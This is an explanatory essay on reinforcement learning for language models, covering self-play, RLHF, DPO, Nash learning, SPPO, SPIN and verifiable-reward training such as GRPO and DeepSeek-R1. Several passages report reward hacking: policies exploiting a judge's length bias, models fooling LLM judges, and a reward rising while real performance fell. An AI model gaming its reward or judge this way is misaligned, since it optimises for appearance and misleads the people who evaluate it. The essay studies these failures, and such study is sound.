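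Karpathy ran into the cold start at OpenAI, in a project called Universe. He wanted an agent that could operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but it pressed keys and clicked more or less at random and almost never earned a reward. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which can already read the page. Karpathy told Patel that the project had come far too early. He also called the field's years of reinforcement learning on games "a misstep", because he never saw how games would lead to something like an accountant. His view of games is a judgement about research strategy, and not everyone shares it. Jang assumes that DeepMind's experience with games now helps it build language models.

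### Why agents that invent a language do not invent English

Agents that start with no shared language can learn to communicate if the game is simple enough. Researchers call this emergent communication. In a basic signalling game, of the kind the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, a sender sees either a circle or a square and sends one of two symbols, X or Y. A receiver sees only the symbol and guesses the shape. Both get 1 point if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

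At first both choose at random, so they succeed half the time. Suppose the sender sees a circle and sends X, and the receiver happens to guess "circle". The reward makes the sender more likely to use X for circles and the receiver more likely to read X as "circle". That makes the next success with X more likely, and eventually X means circle and Y means square. If the first few successes had paired Y with circles instead, the agents could have settled on the opposite code, which scores just as well.

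With ten objects and ten symbols, 10! = 3,628,800 codes all earn the maximum score, and nothing in the payoffs favours the one English speakers use. The agents also have no reason to mark distinctions that the game doesn't reward, so they have no use for a past tense if it never matters when something happened. A richer game would reward a richer code, but the sounds, spellings and idioms of English are products of history, and an agent can learn them only from English speakers or their writing. Even models that start with fluent English can drift away from it if the reward depends only on the outcome of a negotiation.

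### What a game costs when the moves are text

The comparison of computation depends heavily on how much the players write. The estimate below assumes a chess network that needs 3 billion arithmetic operations to evaluate a position, with 800 evaluations per move, as in AlphaZero's training. The language model uses 100 billion parameters to generate each token, with about 2 operations per parameter. Each of its messages is 5,000 tokens long, including the private reasoning behind it.

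| | Chess with search | Language game |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per move or message | 2.4 × 10¹² | 10¹⁵ |
| Moves or messages per game | 100 | 20 |
| Operations per game | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

On these assumptions, a language game takes about 80 times as much computation as a chess game. But a game in which a model with 7 billion parameters writes 20 messages of 50 tokens each takes only 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, less than the chess game with its search. This helps explain why research groups with modest budgets can run self-play on small models and short games.

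A large developer could run even the computationally demanding version. Playing 44 million of these games, as many as AlphaZero played of chess, would take about 9 × 10²³ operations. Learning from them would take about three times that, for a total of 3.5 × 10²⁴. This is roughly 12 times the figure the Dwarkesh Podcast gives for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and Patel remarks there that today's leading language models take orders of magnitude more computation than AlphaGo Zero did. The stronger objection is that the developer could use the same computation to pretrain the model on nearly 6 trillion tokens, which at 1 bit each provide about 130,000 times as many bits as the games.

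Operation counts also understate how much longer the language game takes. A model can read a whole passage in parallel, but it writes one token at a time, and the hardware spends much of that time moving parameters and stored context out of memory. At 100 tokens per second, a game of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes, while a chess game of 100 moves at AlphaZero's 40 milliseconds each takes 4 seconds. Developers can run many games at once, but the policy may change before the slow ones finish. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that reinforcement learning on language models is very sensitive to training on attempts from an outdated version of the policy, whereas older game-playing agents could reuse old games freely.

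A first attempt may use more computation and money than the task requires. Jang says that the open-source Go program KataGo cut the computation needed to learn strong play from scratch by a factor of 40, and that he spent about $3,000 on the final run of his own program. But his program had the advantage of training against KataGo, and at the time of the interview he was still checking whether it could learn from scratch.

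### What would make games more informative

The most effective remedy is to begin self-play with a pretrained model. AlphaStar similarly imitated human StarCraft players before it competed. A pretrained model can write a sensible offer on its first attempt, so the games produce different results and the advantages are no longer all zero. If it still fails too often, developers can add mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want. For a bargaining game, this could be transcripts of skilled negotiators. Mid-training raises the share of attempts that succeed and reduces how much the reward has to change the model's behaviour.

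Rewards during a game would provide more bits than a single reward at the end, if somebody could judge which moves were good. Karpathy told Patel that many labs try to use language models as judges, but that a model trained against such a judge for a long time will almost certainly find ways to fool it. Another option is a network that estimates the final result partway through, as AlphaZero's did, but according to the 2026 essay this has worked poorly for language models so far.

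Thinking Machines mentions that an agent could learn more from each attempt by learning to predict what it observes as well as how to earn reward. In a language game, a model could learn to predict the opponent's messages, which contain thousands of tokens. This would be useful against people or unfamiliar models. It would add little in self-play, where the opponent is a copy whose probabilities the model already has, unless the two players hold different private information.

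Shorter games would also help, because the same computation would produce more results. None of these measures would bring games close to pretraining in bits per token, but reinforcement learning on maths problems is not close either, because a checked answer also provides at most one bit per attempt. The number of bits therefore gives developers no reason to choose maths over games once a model has been pretrained.

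## Training on human and AI preferences

Most requests to a language model have no winner and no answer that a program could check. If someone asks for ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career, one reply may be much better than another, but no rule determines which. So developers ask people to compare answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the comparisons into a reward. Each comparison has a winner and a loser, but RLHF is not usually a game between two policies, although some researchers have tried to make it one.

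### How RLHF works

InstructGPT, OpenAI's model from 2022, is outdated, but its developers described every step of its training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine model-written answers for each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

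From these pairs, the researchers trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a predicted preference:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training widens the gap between the scores after a choice of A and narrows it after a choice of B, with gradients of size 0.27 and 0.73 respectively. If people choose A in 73% of such comparisons, these changes cancel on average and the gap stays about the same. The prediction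 depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%.

The contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training group with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%. The highest accuracy a model could have reached depends on how the disagreements were spread across comparisons. If every comparison had been equally disputed, always predicting the majority's choice would have been right about 84% of the time. If contractors had been unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, no model could have done better than 73%.

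In the last stage, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy, makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward includes a KL penalty:

reward = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference model, in this case the model after imitation. An answer costs more if the policy has become much more likely to give it than the reference model was. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the answer with the highest score. With it, the best policy is

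π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, with the same scores of 1.2 and 0.2. If β is 0.5, the best policy gives A 65% of the time. A stronger penalty, with β at 1, holds it to 40%, and a weak one, with β at 0.2, lets it rise to 97%. AlphaStar used the same kind of anchor to stay close to human StarCraft play, and researchers later used one for Diplomacy.

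The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was the same size but lacked this training, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Their comparisons provided very little information by the standards of pretraining. They covered 33,000 prompts, and even if the contractors had ranked nine answers to each one, the rankings would have contained at most about 610,000 bits. But the reward model could then score as many new answers as the researchers wanted, and the last stage used no further human labels.

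### Preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The method's original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), reports that it performs as well as PPO-based RLHF or better, with almost no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the score:

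r(x, y) = β × ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × ln Z(x)

Z(x) is hard to calculate because it is a sum over every possible answer. But any two answers to a prompt have the same Z(x), so it cancels out of the difference in scores that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. In the example with β at 0.5, A rose from 20% to 65%, a log-ratio of 1.18, and B fell from 80% to 35%, a log-ratio of −0.82. The difference is 2, and multiplying by β gives 1, which is the original difference in scores. The policy's own probabilities therefore imply the 73% preference.

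DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so that the preferences implied by its probabilities match people's choices. If a person preferred answer w to answer l, the loss is

−ln σ(β × ln(π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)) − β × ln(π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In its basic form, this is supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs, and the policy does not write any answers during training.

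The loss depends only on how probable the two answers are relative to each other. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 20% to 15% and the other from 80% to 10%, while a third answer that was not part of the comparison takes the remaining 75%. The loss falls, even though the policy now gives the preferred answer less often. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which DPO lowered the probability of the losing answers but barely changed that of the winning ones.

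### AI feedback

A language model can also make the comparisons. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, had a model judge answers against them, and used its judgements to train an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They did this partly so that developers could change the objective by rewriting a principle instead of collecting new labels. People still choose the principles, but they no longer have to read every pair of answers.

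With AI feedback, a model compares the answers instead of a person. The rest of the process is the same, so a developer can use the model's choices to fit a reward model or run DPO.

### One policy and a fixed judge

Ouyang and colleagues describe their training environment as a "bandit". The environment presents a random prompt, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The answer has no effect on the next prompt, and no other agent replies to it. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the reward model and the reference model stay fixed while the policy learns. This makes training a single-agent problem, because an answer's reward does not depend on what any other policy would have written.

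In self-play, an opponent that keeps losing to the same trick learns to defend against it. A fixed reward model doesn't learn, so if it overrates some kind of answer, it will keep doing so throughout training.

Developers can update the judge between rounds. Ouyang and colleagues note that they could collect comparisons of the newest policy's answers and fit a new reward model, although most of their comparisons came from models trained only by imitation. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a judge that scores answers against written criteria, with new criteria drawn from comparisons between answers during reinforcement learning. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training on fixed criteria written by people.

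Even if developers update the judge, it is not an opponent like the copy of itself that AlphaZero plays against. The updates are meant to make the judge identify good answers more accurately, and developers don't reward it when the policy does badly.

The model being trained can also act as the judge. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding agent compares pairs of its own successful attempts at a task and chooses the one with better working habits. Every ten training steps, the researchers compared 200 of these judgements with those of another model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was around 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and fell somewhat late in training, though the agent kept improving at its tasks. Agreement between two models does not show that either is right, and errors by either one could have caused the decline.

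### How a policy exploits its judge

A reward model is most reliable for answers similar to the ones people compared in its training data. Suppose people tended to choose longer answers because these contained more information, and the reward model learned to add 0.1 to the score for every 100 characters. The policy could then raise an answer's score by 1 by adding 1,000 characters of padding that helps no reader. The predicted chance that a person would prefer this answer to an otherwise equal one would rise from 50% to 73%.

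Something like this seems to have happened in experiments by Wu and colleagues. They trained versions of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, against PairRM, a judge with only 0.4 billion. One version used identity preference optimisation (IPO), which resembles DPO but has a different loss. Over three rounds, this version's average answer grew to 2,760 characters, from 1,676 for the original model. PairRM preferred the final IPO model to all the others. But in a test with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and a correction for length, the IPO model's win rate fell from 23.8% after the first round to 20.1% after the third. Wu and colleagues believe that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers. This would explain why the two judges disagreed, but it is an inference, because the experiments did not vary length separately.

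Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit exploitation by keeping the policy near answers that the judge can assess. The penalty also limits real improvements, because it depends only on how far the probabilities have moved, not on why they moved. *CDRRM* (2026) argues that a single opaque score is inherently open to exploitation and proposes written criteria for each prompt, which people can inspect. A policy can still exploit written criteria, for example by mentioning every required point without explaining any of them.

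### When no single score fits

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that every answer has a score on one scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this rules out cycles, which may occur in real preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible.

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three kinds of people. Suppose 30% of people prefer answer A to B, 35% prefer B to C and 35% prefer C to A, and each person chooses at random between the other pairs. A then beats B in 30% + 70%/2 = 65% of comparisons. By the same calculation, B beats C in 67.5% of comparisons, and C beats A in 67.5%.

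If the reward model is trained on each pair equally often, it gives the highest score to B, which wins 51.25% of its comparisons on average, compared with 50% for C and 48.75% for A. A policy that only maximises this score will always answer B, although people prefer A to B 65% of the time. If the first group grew to 36% and the others shrank to 32% each, the policy would always answer A instead.

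The same preferences define a game. Two policies each write an answer to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The payoffs add up to 1, so subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum, which means it has a minimax strategy. In the example, that strategy is to give answer A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. Against this mixture, A wins 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.325 = 50% of comparisons, and so do B and C. If the three groups were the same size, the minimax strategy would be to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

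Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture of answers reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a single answer does. But each user receives only one answer, drawn at random regardless of which group they belong to, so asking users what they want would serve them better.

The KL penalty also reduces the contrast. The three scores in the example are nearly equal, so if the reference model gave each answer a third of the time and β were 0.5, the RLHF policy would give B only about 36% of the time. No other policy could then beat the RLHF policy in much more than 51% of comparisons.

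Even without cycles, maximising the average score can conflict with winning the most comparisons. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.2, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts every preference perfectly. One policy gives the worst answer two thirds of the time and the best answer one third, for an average score of 0.73. Another always gives the middle answer and scores 0.69, but wins 50.5% of comparisons against the first. A policy that always gave the best answer would beat both, so the two aims conflict only if something prevents the policy from doing that.

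It is unclear how often any of this matters in practice. Wu and colleagues cite psychological evidence from 1969 that people's choices can be inconsistent. They also cite a finding by Munos and colleagues that a model that reads both answers together predicts preferences more accurately than one that scores each answer separately. That finding could have causes other than cycles, since the Bradley-Terry formula can also fail when preferences are consistent.

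### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. They looked for a policy that no other policy could beat, with a KL penalty on both players. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), which builds on this work, identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better answers more often, but not always the best one.

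Their algorithm, Nash-MD, has the current policy write one answer and an opponent write another. The preference model compares them, and the policy is updated with this advantage:

advantage = (probability that the first answer wins) − 1/2 − τ × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The first two terms are positive if the answer is more likely to win than lose, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model, with probabilities proportional to π^(1−β) × π_ref^β. Here β sets the blend and doesn't affect the penalty. At β = 0 the policy plays against itself, and at β = 1 it plays against the fixed reference model.

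Nash-MD's latest policy approaches equilibrium, whereas under fictitious play only the average of all past policies does. This avoids the need to store many copies of a large model. The proof of convergence covers only policies that can adjust the probability of each answer separately, so it does not extend to neural networks.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text, with PaLM 2, a large language model, as the judge. The best of six Nash-MD variants, with β at 0.125, beat a model trained with RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons. Plain self-play beat the RLHF model in 48.9%, and training against only the fixed reference model did so in 14.8%. The poor result from training against a fixed opponent supports the idea behind self-play, that the opponent should improve with the policy. But all these methods beat the original model at least 94% of the time, so most of the improvement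 did not depend on the choice of method.

The comparison with RLHF is less informative. RLHF used a reward model in training, while the other method used a preference model, and Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods closely. They say the experiment does not establish that one is better.

### Self-play preference optimisation

Wu and colleagues' method, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), uses a simpler update. In each round, it multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(η × w), where w is the answer's average win rate against the current policy and η is a step size. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

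If preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the latest policy can keep cycling while the average of all its versions approaches equilibrium. Wu and colleagues proved convergence for this average, but in practice they kept only the newest policy and ran three rounds.

A language model can't list every possible answer, so SPPO samples five from the policy for each prompt, and PairRM compares them in pairs. Training uses the answers with the highest and lowest scores. For each, it moves the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability towards η × (w − 1/2), where w is the answer's estimated win rate against the policy and η is a constant. Unlike DPO, this gives each answer its own target, so the winning answer has to become more likely.

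The researchers applied SPPO to Mistral-7B with about 60,000 prompts, a third of them in each round.

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0: win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Arena-Hard: difficult user requests | 12.6 | 18.7 | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| MT-Bench: conversations, scored out of 10 | 7.51 | 7.21 | 7.49 | 7.59 |
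| Open LLM Leaderboard: average of six tests | 65.7 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.4 |

SPPO's large gains were on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers. Scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tests knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, hardly changed. SPPO seems to have made the model's answers more appealing without making the model much more capable.

SPPO's advantage over DPO depends on which DPO model it is compared with. Wu and colleagues ran DPO for three rounds, with new answers each time, and their model scored 22.3% on AlpacaEval. Another team's model, trained by the same general method with the same judge, scored 26.4%. SPPO's lead over that model is about 2 points, less than the difference between the two DPO models. SPPO raised the score of a stronger starting model, Llama-3-8B, from 22.9% to 38.8%.

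SPPO inherits the faults of its judge, PairRM, because equilibrium means only that PairRM would not prefer another policy. If PairRM favours long answers, the equilibrium policy will too. SPPO's answers grew 29% longer over the three rounds, a smaller increase than IPO's. Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO did not over-optimise, because using PairRM to pick the best of 16 answers from the final model still raised its AlpacaEval score, to 32.1%. This shows that PairRM could still recognise better answers, but it does not rule out that the policy had gained from PairRM's bias.

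*S-SPPO* (2026) identifies another weakness. SPPO uses the size of the judge's preference unadjusted, even if the two answers mean almost the same thing. The paper proposes adjusting the preference according to how similar the answers are in meaning.

### Why SPIN is closer to imitation

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) also has a model play against earlier versions of itself, but it needs no judge. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a set of prompts and good answers. The old version of the model answers each prompt, and the new version learns to prefer the dataset's answer, however good the old version's answer is. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a toolkit for this kind of training, explains that the loss is the same as DPO's.

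One example in the SPIN paper is a question about how people in Southampton commute. The dataset's answer says that current figures are unavailable and mentions buses, trains and taxis. The original model invented exact percentages for cars, bicycles and walking. After one round of SPIN, it described the options without the percentages. Ordinary imitation would only have trained the model on the better answer, while SPIN also made the model's own mistake less likely.

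Chen and colleagues prove that training stops when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. Under ideal conditions, each round produces

new probability ∝ old probability × (probability in the data / old probability)^(1/λ)

Suppose 80% of the dataset's answers to a question are of type A and 20% are of type B, and the model starts by giving each type half the time. With λ at 2, the share of A rises to 67% after one round and 74% after two, and then approaches 80%. With λ at 1, it reaches 80% in a single round. It never exceeds 80%, even if A is always the better answer. SPIN has the same optimum as supervised fine-tuning. AlphaZero had no such limit because its reward came from winning games, even with moves no person had ever played.

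SPIN still raised the Open LLM Leaderboard score of a model that had already trained on the dataset from 58.1 to 63.2, while further rounds of ordinary imitation added less than one point. After two rounds, the SPIN model also scored higher than a version trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons made by GPT-4. The gains shrank from 2.7 points in the first round to 1.3 in the second, and then towards zero, as expected if the model was approaching a fixed target.

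The dialogues in this dataset came from OpenAI's Turbo models, although the paper describes the target as human data and says that SPIN does not need help from a stronger model. The experiment therefore shows a small model getting better at imitating a stronger one, and gives little evidence about whether self-play can improve a model without a stronger one to imitate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits performance, and suggest a changing target as a way to exceed human level.

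### What developers report using

Lambert's 2026 account of post-training still includes preference training among the standard methods. The most specific public example cited here is *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model for businesses. Cohere considered three methods that learn from existing comparisons, including DPO and IPO, and added its own, self-improving robust preference optimisation (SRPO).

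SRPO is the closest method to a preference game known to have been used in a production model. Its objective involves two policies, one that learns to improve answers and one that learns to write answers the first cannot improve. *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that a single supervised loss on existing data can solve for both, so the policies never have to play each other during training. The trained model can write an answer and then revise it several times.

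Descriptions of the newest models are vaguer. OpenAI's brief description of GPT-6 Astra's training does not specify whether a fitted reward model, written principles or something else graded the answers during reinforcement learning. Research papers from 2026 still treat Bradley-Terry reward models as the standard starting point, including papers such as *CDRRM* that propose replacing them.

No developer has publicly reported using Nash learning, SPPO or SPIN in a production model. Wu and colleagues point out, however, that Direct Nash Optimization, another method derived from game theory, is in practice essentially DPO repeated on new answers. A developer that reports repeated DPO may therefore be using much the same procedure without calling it a game.

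## Training on tasks with checkable results

A program can check the answers to some requests, such as contest problems in mathematics and programming. Developers can train models on these using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model learns from the results of its own attempts, as AlphaZero did, but it has no opponent.

### Scoring a group of attempts

The model attempts the same question several times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), GRPO and its variants are now the dominant algorithms for training agents, which are models that use tools such as search engines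 and databases.

GRPO compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. This calculation gives more weight to whichever result is rarer.

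| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a group if all eight attempts fail, as in a cold start, or if all eight succeed. (The standard deviation is then zero, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) With a success rate of p, all eight attempts have the same result with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 10% when p is 25% but 92% when p is 1% or 99%. Questions are therefore useful only if the model solves them sometimes but not always.

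The full objective, which training tries to increase, is

average over the group of [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × KL]

Here ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a correct attempt stops contributing to the objective once it is 20% more likely, which prevents one lucky group from changing the policy too much. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out a version that applies the ratio to each token separately. The last term is the KL penalty.

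PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, usually needs a second network to estimate how well an attempt will turn out, much as AlphaZero's network estimated who would win. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this saves the memory another copy of the model would need, although GRPO often needs many more attempts per question. GRPO also avoids judging half-finished reasoning, which the model may later discard.

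### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the landmark public report on this kind of training, describes two models that DeepSeek built from the same 671-billion-parameter pretrained model. An outside researcher said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models up to that point in 2025 might have taken some inspiration from R1.

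The first model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. It did not depend on how the model reasoned. DeepSeek also avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

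The reasoning tasks were 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming problems, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Even an exact check can reward bad reasoning. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question gets two of eight attempts right on average, and GRPO gives those guesses the same +1.73 it would give two sound solutions.

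On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from many attempts. The model's answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek had not taught the model to recheck its work, but rechecking led to more right answers. The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, excluding the base model's pretraining.

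It is less clear how much of this ability came from pretraining. The base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether that mattered, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version, so reasoning copied from OpenAI's reasoning models can't explain the whole effect. But DeepSeek's early attempts with other small models produced no meaningful gains, which suggests that the method needs a fairly capable base model.

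R1-Zero was also a poor general assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and its scores on tests of instruction-following and general usefulness were far below those of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model made from the same base. The second model, R1, corrected these problems.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: contest mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
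| Codeforces: share of human programmers outperformed | 58.7% | 80.4% | 96.3% |
| IF-Eval: following precise instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0: answers preferred by a model judge | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1's training alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. The model first imitated a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. DeepSeek next collected about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only correct attempts, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other work. The model imitated these, then trained for a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used rewards from preference models only in the last 400 steps, because the model might learn to exploit them if it trained on them for longer. In one experiment, the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising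 while performance on programming problems fell.

### Long tasks with tools

R1 couldn't use tools, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. Much of the published work since then has tried to extend RLVR to longer tasks. An agent might have to search a customer database, read several records, do a calculation and send a message, and a mistake at any step could spoil the result.

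Long attempts also slow down training, since each update ordinarily waits for the slowest attempt in the batch. *AREAL* (Fu, 2025) describes a system in which some machines keep generating attempts while others update the model. It trained up to 2.77 times as fast on maths and code with the same number of GPUs, and final performance was at least as good. The system limits how outdated the attempts can become and adjusts the algorithm to account for those that are still somewhat outdated, so engineers can at least reduce the problem of sensitivity to old attempts.

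The larger difficulty is that a single reward at the end may come too rarely. *Agent World Model* (2026) trains agents with GRPO in artificially generated environments and gives a reward of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. A language model assigns these rewards with the help of code. If the agent makes a tool call in the wrong format, the attempt ends immediately with a negative reward, which also saves computation.

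Another option is a rubric, a list of criteria for one task. Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on 3,000 tasks. In one sample task, the model has to find the change in billing complaints between two months and the last login of an employee who commented on a certain ticket, and then compare customer ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each criterion as passed or failed, and the reward was the share of essential criteria passed. After training, the model met at least three quarters of the criteria on 17.3% of test tasks, up from 7.7%. It also made fewer failed tool calls and more often stopped when it had finished.

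Partial rewards matter because GRPO trains the model on differences in reward within a group of attempts. Suppose a task has five essential criteria and no attempt meets them all. If one of four attempts meets three criteria and the others meet one each, the rewards are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The advantages are +1.73 for the best attempt and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as if one attempt had fully succeeded and the other three had failed. An all-or-nothing reward would have given four zeros, leaving no differences to learn from. But GRPO also magnifies small differences, so one badly chosen criterion can push the model just as hard in the wrong direction.

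Dumitru and colleagues say that without partial credit most training batches would have taught the model nothing, since more than 85% of attempts failed to solve the task completely. Their post doesn't report a run with an all-or-nothing reward, and they work at Scale, a company that offers the training dataset to customers. Whether their claim holds depends on how the successes were distributed across tasks. If every task had a 15% success rate, only 27% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. The share would be much higher if the model solved a few easy tasks reliably and never solved the rest.

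### When a model does the checking

Writing rubrics by hand for thousands of tasks is impractical, so developers have language models write them. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), a model writes the criteria from the task description and the available tools, without seeing any attempt. The criteria cover whether the agent did the task, chose suitable tools, used correct parameters and based its answer on what the tools returned. Small judge models using these rubrics gave a stronger and more stable training signal than much larger judges with generic instructions, which suggests that precise criteria mattered more than the judge's size.

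*DRACO* (2026) instead generates the rubrics from the policy's own attempts. The judge also identifies which steps of an attempt met or failed each criterion, so the method can divide the attempt's advantage among its steps instead of giving every token the same amount. This raised the completion rate on AppWorld, a test of tasks across everyday apps, by 15.9 points. The trained model matched or exceeded one trained with the true success signal on the same budget.

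That result suggests that developers can sometimes replace an exact check with a good rubric. However, the researchers could tell that the rubric worked only because an exact check existed in that setting. Where no such check exists, the judge "defines the objective rather than estimating it", as *DRACO* puts it, and how good the judge must be is an open question. Rubric training lies between RLVR and the AI feedback used in preference training, because its criteria are more specific than a general preference but a model still has to apply them.

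### A fixed environment and a learning opponent

Unlike the opponent in self-play, the questions and the checker in RLVR normally stay the same.

| | AlphaZero | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the reward | The rules of the game | An answer key, tests or a rubric |
| What the policy faces | A copy that improves with it | Tasks that do not respond to its progress |
| Success rate as it improves | Stays near 50% | Rises towards 100% |
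| Source of harder challenges | The stronger copy | People or task generators |

A fixed target makes progress easier to achieve and measure. If the average reward on a set of tasks is J(θ), a sufficiently small and accurate gradient step increases J, and the next step starts from that higher value. In self-play, the average reward U(θ, φ) also depends on the opponent's parameters φ. A step that increases U against the current φ may be useless once φ changes, which is how a policy can cycle through rock, paper and scissors. The average score also does not show how strong the policy is, because any policy averages 0 against itself in a symmetric zero-sum game.

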